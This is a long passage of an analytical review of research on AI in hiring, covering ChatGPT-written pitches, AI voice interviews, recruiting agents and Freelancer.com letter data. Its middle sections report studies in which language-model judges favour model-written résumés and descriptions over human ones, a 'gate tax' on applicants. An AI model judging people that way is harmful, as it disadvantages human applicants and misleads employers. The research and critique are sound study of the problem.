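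ChatGPT raised the reading level of the pitches from roughly that of a final-year high school student to that of a final-year college student. Receivers' average rating rose only from 2.83 to 2.91, and the variance of their ratings fell by about 9%. Receivers put the average chance that a writer was an expert at 45% with or without ChatGPT, but they became worse at telling which writers were experts when ChatGPT was used. Their errors grew by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure, and they offered 6% to 9% more for the additional evidence, or a little over $2 per pitch.

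The loss of information behind the 4% to 9% figure is real but small. The figure comes from the logarithms of two measures, the receivers' uncertainty and their squared error. Logarithms give a lot of weight to the difference between an almost perfect guess and a fairly good one. The ordinary squared error barely changed, from about 0.304 to 0.307, well within the margin of error. The paper's counts suggest that receivers mostly became more cautious. Confident correct answers fell from 22% to 19% of the total, and confident wrong answers fell from 17% to 16%.

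Receivers learned little from the pitches even without ChatGPT. Answering "50%" to every pitch would have produced a squared error of 0.25, which is lower than the receivers' error without ChatGPT. Across all the pitches, they gave real experts an average 47% chance of being experts and pretenders 43%. The experiment therefore can't show how much AI would reduce what employers learn from letters they can judge well. The tailored letters at Freelancer.com are better evidence of that.

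To estimate the covariance, Cowgill and colleagues compared ratings of each sender's pitches in the same field, with and without ChatGPT, and checked whether experts gained more than non-experts. The estimate was −0.012 (p = 0.072), which falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. It is also tiny. Because half the pitches came from experts, a covariance of −0.012 means that non-experts gained about 0.05 points more than experts on the five-point scale.

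The design leaves some doubt about what caused the gains. The ChatGPT version was always a second draft, and people often improve a pitch on the second attempt without help. Nobody's job or investment was at stake. Receivers also saw a label on each pitch, which employers on Freelancer.com never had.

### Why some senders became easier to judge

The small overall covariance combines opposite results for two groups of senders. It was −0.034 among senders from English-speaking countries, such as the United States and South Africa, where non-experts gained about 0.14 points more than experts on the five-point scale. It was +0.056 among senders from other countries, such as Poland and Mexico, where experts gained about 0.22 points more than non-experts.

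Screening accuracy changed in the directions the model predicts. On the logarithmic measure, ChatGPT raised receivers' squared error by about 19% for senders from English-speaking countries and lowered it by about 16% for senders from other countries.

Cowgill and colleagues had expected something like this. A Polish entrepreneur who has spent years in education may know the English names of the relevant software and teaching methods even if her general English is weak, and she can use them to direct and correct ChatGPT. A Polish non-expert has neither the vocabulary nor the fluency. But a native speaker with no experience of the field can keep asking follow-up questions until her pitch sounds convincing. In support of this account, experts from non-English-speaking countries changed their pitches more than non-experts did when they got access to ChatGPT.

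This is the best evidence that AI can improve screening, but it isn't strong. The receivers' squared error fell, but their uncertainty did not. The covariance estimates use 16,089 pairs of ratings from only 343 people, so the margins of error are too narrow if they were calculated as though the pairs were independent. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* also notes that ChatGPT improved ratings less, on average, for senders from non-English-speaking countries. Becoming easier to judge helps the experts among them and hurts the others, and the group as a whole may still fall behind its English-speaking competitors.

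The covariance could also have changed since 2023. Newer models need less guidance, so knowing the right terms may no longer give an expert the same advantage. The covariance also depends on the tool's design. Freelancer.com's one-click tool produces a letter without asking the worker anything, which gives her little chance to use what she knows. A tool that first asked about past projects would get more material from workers who had done some. Cowgill and colleagues point out that AI companies can influence the covariance through such design choices, and can choose whether to help strong applicants stand out or help weak ones get past the screening. Helping weak applicants may be more profitable, since they may be more willing to pay.

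### Interviews for a few dollars

Even if letters become less informative, an employer can come out ahead by collecting other evidence. Take the worst case in the table, in which AI leaves the employer with an error of 0.70. Suppose she adds an interview that is as informative as the letter was before AI, with noise unrelated to the letter's. Her error is then

1 / (1/0.70 + 1) = 0.41,

which is lower than the 0.50 she had when everyone wrote their own letters. Employers have always known that interviews help, but a recruiter's time is too expensive to interview everyone.

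In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested whether AI can conduct job interviews. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruiting company that hires call-centre workers in the Philippines for American and European clients. From March to June 2025, they randomly assigned 40,103 of 67,056 eligible applications to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to human recruiters, and the rest to a choice between the two. The agent identified itself as AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter made the hiring decision after reviewing the interview and test. The AI therefore gathered information for the evaluator but did not judge it. The experiment did not vary whether applicants used AI themselves.

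| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed after one month, among those who started | 82.0% | 81.9% |

The AI interviews led to 12% more offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still employed a month later. Of the company's recruiters, 61% had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse. If recruiters had merely lowered their standards after AI interviews, the extra hires should have left sooner, but the last row of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows that they stayed just as often. A later version of the study (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

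Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* slightly overstates the results. It reports that, among people who accepted an offer and started work, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay. But the 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, and it arises because more of those interviewed by AI turned up for the job.

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI did better because it collected more relevant information. It covered at least ten of the guide's fourteen topics in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. The 2026 version emphasises consistency. When recruiters ask different questions, some of the differences between applicants' interviews come from the recruiters. An interviewer that asks everyone much the same questions removes this noise. In the model above, cutting the noise variance from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the error without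 AI from 0.50 to 0.33.

However, recruiters relied less on the AI's interviews than on human ones. When a recruiter had done the interview, a score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 9 percentage points. When the AI had done it, the increase was between 4 and 5 points, and recruiters gave more weight to the language test. They may have distrusted good information, or the scores they gave to AI interviews may have been less meaningful.

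A simpler explanation for some of the additional offers may be that the AI ended fewer interviews early. Human interviewers ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant failed a requirement, such as living close enough to the office, while the AI did so in about 7%. If some of those early rejections were mistakes, AI did improve the screening, but by letting more applicants finish the interview rather than by learning more from each answer.

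Hiring also took longer with AI interviews, as the median time from application to first day at work rose from 19 days to 22. The AI reached applicants sooner, but recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to decide, compared with 2.6 days after their own interviews. The savings also depend on wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system, while a human interview costs $2.48 in a low-wage country such as the Philippines and $6.37 in a high-wage one. At Philippine wages, the cheapest AI recovers the setup cost after 8,475 interviews, and the most expensive never does. These are rough estimates based partly on another vendor's public prices.

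*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, notes that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one type of job. The type of job matters a lot because call-centre workers talk on the phone for a living, so a phone interview is practically a sample of their work, which it wouldn't be for a programmer. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best. After the study ended, he took an unpaid advisory position at PSG, which the paper discloses.

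AI interviews may also help employers because they take up applicants' time. *Better Together* (2025) describes an AI interview that takes 30 to 40 minutes. In one of its field experiments, employers received 4,323 applications and invited every applicant to do the interview, but only 1,108 completed it. Finishing may show that an applicant particularly wants the job, whatever she says in the interview. This is Spence's mechanism again, since applicants have to spend time on the interview while recruiters spend little.

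Applicants would be spared that effort if they could send an AI to the interview in their place or read out its answers. Jabarian and Henkel list applicants reading from a script among the risks an AI interviewer has to guard against. An employer who loses three-quarters of her applicants at this step also can't tell how many good ones dropped out because they had no free half-hour or had other offers.

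### Agents and the cost of matching

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) applies the optimistic argument to whole markets in which AI agents act for people or companies, for example by finding suitable jobs and applying to them. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using a market strongly influence how firms and markets are organised. These include the costs of finding a buyer or seller, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps its promises. Agents could do much of this work for very little money.

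A job seeker can read only a small fraction of the advertisements, and an employer can seriously consider only a few of the people who might suit her. AI agents could search through all the advertisements and candidates. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt agents first in markets where there are many possible partners or choosing takes a lot of effort, such as job search, college admissions and purchasing between businesses.

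AI could improve matches between applicants and jobs even if employers can't tell who is most able. The model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* ranks everyone from worst to best, but applicants also suit some jobs more than others. They have less reason to lie about fit than about ability. A programmer who hates meetings, for example, gains little from convincing an employer that she loves them, because she will have to attend them. AI agents that exchange detailed information about what each side wants could therefore produce better matches. Someone who urgently needs an income will still say that any job suits her. Cowgill and colleagues expect some faking to remain, but they agree that this exchange of information could be a promising use of AI.

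Shahidi and colleagues also argue that agents could make new kinds of markets practical by reducing the cost of verifying identities, learning people's preferences and enforcing commitments. For instance, an employer's agent might confirm a degree with the university that awarded it. The employer would then not have to rely on the applicant's own description of her education, which AI could inflate.

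The evidence for this is still thin, and the chapter is mainly a theoretical argument. Shahidi and colleagues cite the interview experiment as an example of what AI can already do for job seekers, along with research by Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton, who found that algorithmic writing help increased applicants' chances of being hired. Such help could well benefit employers too, because a badly written résumé may hide relevant experience. Clearer writing would then give the employer more information, much as ChatGPT seems to have done for experts from non-English-speaking countries. But a tool that made weak applicants look strong would also get more of them hired, so showing that employers benefit requires evidence that the additional workers do the job well. It also matters that someone who gets help with a résumé usually supplies the facts herself, which a one-click letter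 doesn't require.

Agents also need information about what their users want, which can be hard to provide. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, and can explain that in a sentence. A buyer cares about dozens of things, from the commute to the neighbours, and couldn't list them all or say exactly how she would trade one against another. Recruiting for a call centre may be closer to selling a house, while choosing a colleague for a small team is more like buying one. The more an agent does, the more others gain from learning its rules and exploiting them, as website owners do when they manipulate search rankings.

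Making job searches easier can also make a market more crowded. An agent that can examine every job can apply to every job, and employers then get the flood of applications that made them turn to AI in the first place. Shahidi and colleagues list congestion among the likely harms and accept that agents could leave a market worse off even when each person is right to use one. Whether agents improve matching therefore depends partly on whether they have a reason to limit their applications, which they lack when applying takes little effort.

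## The case that models favour text written by models

When an employer uses a model to judge applications, the model might favour text that a model wrote. An applicant who wrote her own letter would then lose to an equally good applicant who used ChatGPT, and the employer would have no reason to notice. Access to the right model would become what Frankel and Kartik call a gaming ability. Galdin and Silbert assumed that people read the letters, and the optimistic arguments depend on AI tools treating every applicant's words alike.

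Language models could favour model-written text in two ways. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good text from another source. AI–AI bias is a tendency to favour options described by any language model over the same options described by people. To benefit from self-preference, an applicant has to guess which model the employer uses, whereas any capable model would let them benefit from AI–AI bias.

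### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, borrowed a design from research on job discrimination, where employers receive identical applications under different names. They kept the item the same and changed who described it. The items were 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each described every item and then chose between a model's description and a human's.

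For products, GPT-4 reduced the seller's text to a list of features, and the models wrote descriptions from that list. For papers, the models wrote an abstract from the rest of the text, with a word limit because their abstracts were otherwise two or three times as long as the originals. For films, they got only the title and year, so they had to recall the plot. Their film summaries may therefore differ from the originals in content as well as style, which makes films the weakest of the three tests.

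*AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study, gives the wording of two of the tasks. In one, a client wants a product recommendation, and the model has to pick a product even if the options are practically identical. In the other, the model picks the one paper that belongs in a literature review. Forced choices like these show how consistently a model prefers one text but not how strongly, since a model with a very slight preference could still choose the same way every time.

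Laurito and colleagues ran every pair in both orders because order sometimes had a large effect on the choice. Llama 3.1 chose the first product description 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with film summaries. Even when both orders are averaged, this bias makes any real preference look weaker. Suppose a model picks the first text in 80% of cases regardless of content, and picks the AI's text in 90% of the rest. Overall, it chooses the AI's text 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time, which looks close to indifference. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the study's public data and found that order alone decided about 40% of the items in a typical run.

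The models may have preferred AI-written descriptions because those descriptions were better. To check this, Laurito and colleagues had thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, make the same choices without knowing who had written what. They count as bias only how much more often the models chose AI text than the assistants did.

| | People choosing GPT-4's text | Models choosing GPT-4's text | People choosing GPT-3.5's text | Models choosing GPT-3.5's text |
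|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

People preferred the sellers' own product descriptions, while the models overwhelmingly preferred GPT-4's. People also leaned towards GPT-4's abstracts for papers, so only part of the models' preference for those abstracts counts as bias. For film summaries written by GPT-3.5, the preferences of people and models did not differ.

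The human texts were not easy to beat. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) points out that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that researchers work hard on their abstracts. The human judges are a weaker part of the study because there were so few of them. The early version also counted "no preference" answers in the human totals, which lowers the human percentages by a few points, far too little to explain the 53-point gap on products.

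A more basic difficulty is that neither the people nor the models could check whether the product was any good. The gap between their choices shows that they judge the same texts differently, but it shows that the models are wrong only if people's choices are the right standard. Kulveit and colleagues accept that one could describe the models as better than people at writing for AI readers. They reply that this is the risk they wanted to investigate.

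### The gate tax

Laurito and colleagues describe two ways such a bias could harm people. In the more cautious scenario, companies and institutions use models to sort large numbers of pitches, and the models favour those written with the best AI available. Anyone who wants equal treatment then has to pay for access to that AI, a price the paper calls a gate tax.

The earlier example of two equally good applicants and a job worth 100 shows why "tax" is a reasonable word. Suppose the employer's software picked AI-written applications 89% of the time, as the models did with GPT-4's product descriptions. Using the tool would raise an applicant's chance from 50% to 89% if her rival wrote unaided, and from 11% to 50% if he used it too. Either way, the tool would be worth 39 to her. But if both paid for it, each would still have a 50% chance. People who can't or won't pay lose opportunities, while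 those who do pay gain only protection from a fault in the software. Laurito and colleagues regard both as injustices.

In their second scenario, which they call speculative, AI agents trade on their own account and nobody else can use the best models. The agents would gradually deal mostly with each other, and people couldn't pay to rejoin the trade.

One reply, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, is that competition gradually reduces discrimination, because a biased employer passes over good people whom her rivals can hire. Laurito and colleagues answer that discrimination can persist in more recent economic models, where finding a match takes time and effort. An employer may also not know that her software has this bias, in which case she won't try to correct it.

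The tax might be small, since many chatbots are free. It would be larger if the newest models kept an advantage. The product results give some reason to expect this, because GPT-4's descriptions did much better than GPT-3.5's. The argument also assumes that the written pitch decides the outcome. A model that reads a cover letter alongside a list of previous jobs has more information than one choosing between two descriptions of the same product.

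### Résumés from before ChatGPT

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, ran a similar test on job applications. They took 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written on the site LiveCareer before language models were common. Each included a summary of the person's skills and goals, typically about 50 words long. Seven widely used models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, read the rest of each résumé and wrote a new summary. Two very small models did the same for comparison. Each model then saw its own summary and the human one, in random order, and picked the stronger candidate. It did not see the rest of the résumé, which was the same for both.

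Their basic measure of bias is

P(chosen | the judge wrote it) − P(chosen | a person wrote it).

If a model picks its own summary in 91 pairs out of 100, its bias is 91% − 9% = 82%. A bias of 0 means the model picks each summary equally often. Eight of the nine models had a bias between 26% and 98%.

A model that wrote better summaries would have good reason to choose them, so this figure mixes bias with quality. Xu and colleagues therefore used a second measure, which compares the two probabilities only among summaries of equally high quality. They estimated it with a regression that takes into account the length, vocabulary, tone and grammar of each summary, and how closely it matches the rest of the résumé. If β is the effect that remains when the judge is the author, measured in log-odds, the bias is

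(e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1).

GPT-4o's β of 2.305 corresponds to a bias of 82%. Six of the seven main models had a bias of between 67% and 82%, and the seventh, the much smaller Mistral-7B, had 28%. An earlier version of the study gave a range of 68% to 88%, which is the range in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025). As a second check, 18 people each compared 30 pairs of summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 consistently chose their own summaries over human ones, even when these readers thought the human one was better.

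The study's design gives the models another advantage, as one of its printed examples shows. In their own summary, the applicant expresses a wish to work in customer service and mentions a friendly attitude. GPT-4o's version for the same person mentions a degree from Ohio State, fluency in two languages, four previous jobs and skill with Microsoft Office. Xu and colleagues asked the judge to consider skills and experience but gave it only the summaries, so choosing the one with more facts is hardly a prejudice. The regression adjusts for this only indirectly, through how well the summary matches the rest of the résumé.

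A second version of the experiment deals with the problem better because the models polished the person's own summary, with instructions not to add or remove anything. The next table compares the two versions, using figures calculated from the study's regression results.

| Judge | Bias when it wrote a new summary | Bias when it polished the person's summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 49% |
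| Llama 3.3 | 79% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 78% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 26% |

The right-hand column is the better estimate of how models react to AI wording, and the bias there is still large. A bias of 49% means GPT-4o picked the polished version about three times out of four. Polishing is also closer to what many applicants do. But a polished summary may well be clearer than the original, so these figures don't show whether the preference would survive a stricter test of equal quality.

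### Its own text, or any model's?

Although Xu and colleagues call this bias self-preference, the comparison with human text can't show that a model prefers its own writing. Each judge compared its own summary with a person's, so a judge that liked AI text in general would give the same result. The study's abstract states that models also prefer their own résumés to those of other models, but the detailed results are mixed:

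| Judge | Other author | Bias before quality controls | Bias after quality controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 | +69% | +15.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | +28% | +12% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | +45% | +5%, not significant |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39% | −18% |
| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | +2% | −3%, not significant |
| Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | −7% | +2%, not significant |

Only DeepSeek-V3 consistently preferred its own summaries, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. That looks more like agreement about which model writes well than like favouritism.

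Żatuchin found much the same in the data of Laurito and colleagues, where all five models had judged all five models' texts. He estimated how popular each model's text was across all judges and how much each judge liked AI text in general, then checked whether judges favoured their own text beyond that. On products, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the extra preference for their own text was 1.9 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of zero. He would almost certainly have detected an effect of 5 points. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but anyone can recompute his figures from the public data.

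These experiments are much stronger evidence for AI–AI bias than for self-preference. An applicant would probably gain a lot by using a capable model and little by guessing which one the employer uses.

### A simulated shortlist

Xu and colleagues also simulated how the bias would affect a shortlist. In each round they took five résumés, put the human and AI summaries of each into a pool of ten, and had a model pick four. They ran 30 rounds for each of 24 occupations. An unbiased model would pick two of each kind on average. Averaged over three models, candidates whose summary came from the evaluating model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business occupations such as sales and accounting, and narrowest in fields such as agriculture and cars.

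If the 60% is a ratio, about 2.5 of the four places went to AI summaries and 1.5 to human ones. But elsewhere the study uses "more likely" for differences in percentage points. If it does so here, the split at the top of the range would be 3.5 to 0.5.

The simulation makes wording matter more than it would in most real hiring. Every person in the pool appears twice with the same career, and the model reads only a few dozen words about each, so little except style distinguishes the two versions. The pool also contains nobody who used a different model. The simulation therefore measures the benefit of using AI at all, although Xu and colleagues present the result as the benefit of using the same model as the employer. No real applicant or employer took part, whereas in peer review there are records of AI-assisted reviewers judging real papers.

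### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the bias. First, they told the judge to look only at the quality of the content and not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. Second, they had the judge vote alongside two very small versions of Llama, which had shown little or no preference for their own text.

| Bias against human summaries | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
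|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction to ignore the author | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Vote with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The instruction takes one sentence and no extra computing, but it worked well only for Llama 3.3. The vote cut the bias by 60% to 71%.

The vote may be less impressive than it looks, because adding random votes would also reduce the bias. Suppose the two small models simply tossed coins. The main judge's choice would then win whenever at least one coin agreed with it, which happens three-quarters of the time. If the judge picks its own summary with probability *p*, the panel picks it with probability

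0.75 × p + 0.25 × (1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5 × p,

and this cuts the bias exactly in half. GPT-4o's 82% would fall to 41% without anyone having judged anything better. The smaller of the two Llamas does seem to have chosen almost at random, since the features in the regression explain practically none of its choices. The real panel did somewhat better than coins would, with 30% for GPT-4o. But random votes would weaken the judge's ability to spot a strong candidate just as much as they weaken its bias, and Xu and colleagues do not report whether the panel still picked good summaries.

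### Why models might favour such text

Xu and colleagues think the cause is self-recognition, a model's ability to distinguish its own writing from that of people or other models. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could do this to some extent, and that models which did it better also favoured their own text more. Xu and colleagues therefore told the judge to ignore who wrote the text, and chose small models for the panel.

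GPT-4o doesn't fit this explanation well, because it had the largest bias against human summaries but is bad at recognising AI writing. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked 72 models whether a person or an AI had written the prose of various documents. GPT-4o was right 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It might still react to a style that it can't correctly label, but "recognition" would then be a misleading name for this. If self-recognition caused the bias, models should also prefer their own text to other models' text, which Żatuchin did not find.

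The other explanation is familiarity. Researchers measure it with perplexity, which shows how poorly a language model predicts a particular text. For a text of *N* words,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N),

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first word, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. If a model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it was built from words the model found likely. According to Żatuchin, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri showed in 2024 that judges give higher scores to low-perplexity text whoever wrote it.

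Familiarity would explain why models favour each other's text. They are trained on much of the same material, so another model's writing should be more predictable to them than a person's unusual phrasing. If so, models could give a human applicant a lower score for writing unusually, even if none of them could identify her writing as human.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested both explanations, self-recognition and familiarity, on nine models, using code, medical answers and simple writing instructions. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that the judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't, as expected if self-recognition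 contributes to the bias. The difference was smaller on medical answers (1.01 against 0.78) and within the margin of error on writing instructions. Familiarity did not fully explain the bias on code either, where the ratio was still 1.48 among the answers that judges found most predictable. The equivalent ratios were only 1.03 on medical answers and 0.94 on writing instructions. Both mechanisms may well be at work, in proportions that depend on the task.

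Pombal and colleagues also found much more self-preference when a judge compares two texts than when it checks one text against a rubric. In both main studies, the judges compared pairs of texts, so the results may overstate the problem for employers who score applications one at a time.

### Tests on newer models

The models in the two main studies all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are far better at recognising AI writing. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 judged the authorship of prose correctly 94% of the time, and that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If recognition causes the bias, newer models could be more biased, though they might also be better at following an instruction to ignore the author.

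Direct tests of self-preference in newer models give mixed results. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and all eight favoured their own. When Claude Opus 5 was the judge, its own answers won 99.4% of the time, but the eight judges together also ranked them first by a wide margin, so some of its preference was probably deserved. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked its own answers higher but gave them slightly lower scores. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found no overall self-preference in GPT-5.4 when it graded how AI agents used software tools. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes much of the self-preference found in such measurements to judges' uncertainty.

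*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the eleven scored the letters from 1 to 10. Because models wrote all the letters, the experiment can't show whether newer models still prefer AI text to human text. The scores do measure how much the choice of model matters in points on a scale, which the forced choices in the older studies could not do.

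When the evaluators saw only the letter, they scored letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most popular writer, 0.45 points above average for the same candidates, and letters by the least popular writer 0.53 below. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage for any writer fell to 0.12 points. In that setting, DeepSeek V4 Flash favoured its own letters most, by 0.22 points, but about half of this was a preference the evaluators shared, since the nine together scored its letters 0.10 above average. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not favour its own letters. For comparison, when the evaluators saw only CVs, they scored well-matched candidates 2.25 points higher than moderately matched ones.

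Pagan and colleagues traced most of the preferences to measurable features of the letters. The evaluators rewarded similarity to the job advertisement far more than anything else. Language models easily produce this crude form of tailoring, which no longer revealed much about workers on Freelancer.com. Some of the apparent bias towards AI text may therefore be a reward for a quality that used to be informative.

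Small differences in score can still decide who makes a shortlist. In the worst combination, the 25 better-matched candidates for a job all used a small version of Llama that runs on a laptop, and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the better candidates lost their places because of which model wrote the letters, in addition to the roughly two who lost them through random variation in scores even when everyone used the same model. Both small models that people can run at home did badly with every evaluator, which gives some support to the idea of a gate tax. But newer models did not always do better. When evaluators saw only the letter, GPT-4o-mini beat its successor, GPT-5-mini, by more than half a point.

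## Did hiring get worse once applicants used AI?

On Freelancer.com, employers gave less weight to tailored letters once applicants had an AI writing tool, but in the following months they filled about as many jobs as before and paid about the same prices. The steady number of hires is roughly consistent with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, which predicts only a small drop. The simulation's main prediction, which is much harder to check, is that different people get the jobs, with employers hiring the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

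### A tool that only some workers could use

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Cui and colleagues analyse 5.8 million bids made from January to September 2023 on 114,244 Freelancer.com jobs. Each bid consists of a price and a letter, and the jobs were in internet marketing or used the web programming language PHP. The site introduced its letter-writing tool on 19 April, and workers whose membership plans didn't include it serve as a comparison group.

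Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. Suppose that average tailoring rises from 0.12 to 0.17 among workers with the tool, and from 0.11 to 0.14 among workers without it. The second group's rise of 0.03 is an estimate of how much the first group would have risen without the tool, so the tool's estimated effect is the remaining 0.02. The groups can start at different levels, but the estimate is only right if both would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

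That assumption needs defending here because workers with access sent about 19 bids in each week they were active, while workers without it sent two. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 five weeks before the launch, and busy freelancers may have adopted it faster than others. Cui and colleagues assume that GPT-4's effect on the difference between the groups levelled off within a month, and they attribute only later changes to the tool. Before either release, the two groups wrote similarly tailored letters and the trends ran roughly in parallel. The estimated effect on tailoring in the first month would remain significant even if the groups had drifted apart after the launch by 38% more than they ever had before it.

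The measure of tailoring is simpler than Galdin and Silbert's. It compares the words in the letter with those in the job post, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere, and runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1. For a job adding a scrolling section to a website, a letter that ended "Plz chat now bro!" scored 0.339, while a fluent letter that could have gone to any employer scored 0.001. The measure is crude, but before the tool was introduced, applicants whose letters scored one standard deviation higher were 17% more likely to get the job.

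Access to the tool raised tailoring by an average of 0.16 standard deviations across all the letters that workers with access sent, but they wrote most of those letters without it. For letters written with the tool, the estimated increase is 1.31 standard deviations.

Weaker writers gained the most. A worker whose earlier letters were one standard deviation less tailored than average gained about 0.032 on the scale from 0 to 1, while a worker one standard deviation above average gained about 0.010. A little of this difference could be regression to the mean, because the equation doesn't subtract similar drift among workers without the tool. In the model from *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a tool that helps weak senders more than strong ones makes the signal less informative. The same would happen here if the workers who wrote better letters were also better at the job.

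Access also seemed to help workers get a callback, which on this site means that the employer opens a private chat. The chance rose by 0.38 percentage points, from a base of 7.4%. But this estimate does not hold under small departures from parallel trends, and Cui and colleagues treat it as only suggestive. Ebanks reports in the CNN article *AI hiring is here. It’s making companies — and job seekers — miserable* that research has found applicants less likely to be hired when job seekers use AI. That could be true when everyone in a market uses it, but the evidence from this site weakly suggests that access improves an individual freelancer's chances.

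### From letters to reputation

Cui and colleagues then estimated how strongly three things predicted employers' choices before and after the launch, comparing bids by the same worker.

| Predictor | Change in its link with callbacks | Change in its link with job offers |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring of the letter | −52% | Fell to about zero |
| Reputation score | +22% | No significant change |
| Price bid | No significant change | No significant change |

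Before the launch, a letter one standard deviation more tailored had a callback chance about 0.49 percentage points higher. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.24 points. Cui and colleagues call this a 52% fall in correlation, although the measure is strictly the slope of a regression line. The slope could have flattened without any change in what employers wanted, if they wanted only a minimum of tailoring and the tool lifted most letters above it. To check this, the researchers sorted letters into ten levels of tailoring and found that the reward for tailoring had fallen at every level.

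Employers reacted within a month, probably because they had read about ChatGPT or noticed how many polished letters they were getting. Few of them hire repeatedly on the site, so they are unlikely to have learned from their own bad hires that quickly. Employers who had hired someone in the three months before the launch cut the weight they gave tailoring by 51%, compared with 28.5% for the others. The first group may have cut it more because they remembered what letters used to look like.

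Employers also became more sceptical of letters written without the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Some of the rest were no doubt written with ChatGPT, but a worker who carefully wrote her own letter in the summer of 2023 probably benefited less from it than she would have in the spring.

Reputation partly made up for the lost information. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%. There is no sign of this shift in whom employers finally hired. Employers also may not have valued reputation more. The site lists bids in order of reputation, so the same pattern would appear if employers read less of the list.

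Meanwhile, the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project did not visibly change. Neither did the average bid, the average winning bid, or the spread of bids within a job. These comparisons over time have no control group, because every employer on the site was exposed to the new letters. Some other change in the market could easily have hidden a small effect.

### Workers who edited the draft

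Workers sent more than three-quarters of the tool's letters within a minute of clicking the button, and about 5% after five minutes or more. Those who had written more tailored letters before the launch tended to spend longer on the tool's drafts.

When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a draft, her chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, an increase of about two-thirds over the 0.44% average for letters written with the tool. Her chance of a callback was 0.64 points higher, an increase of about a tenth.

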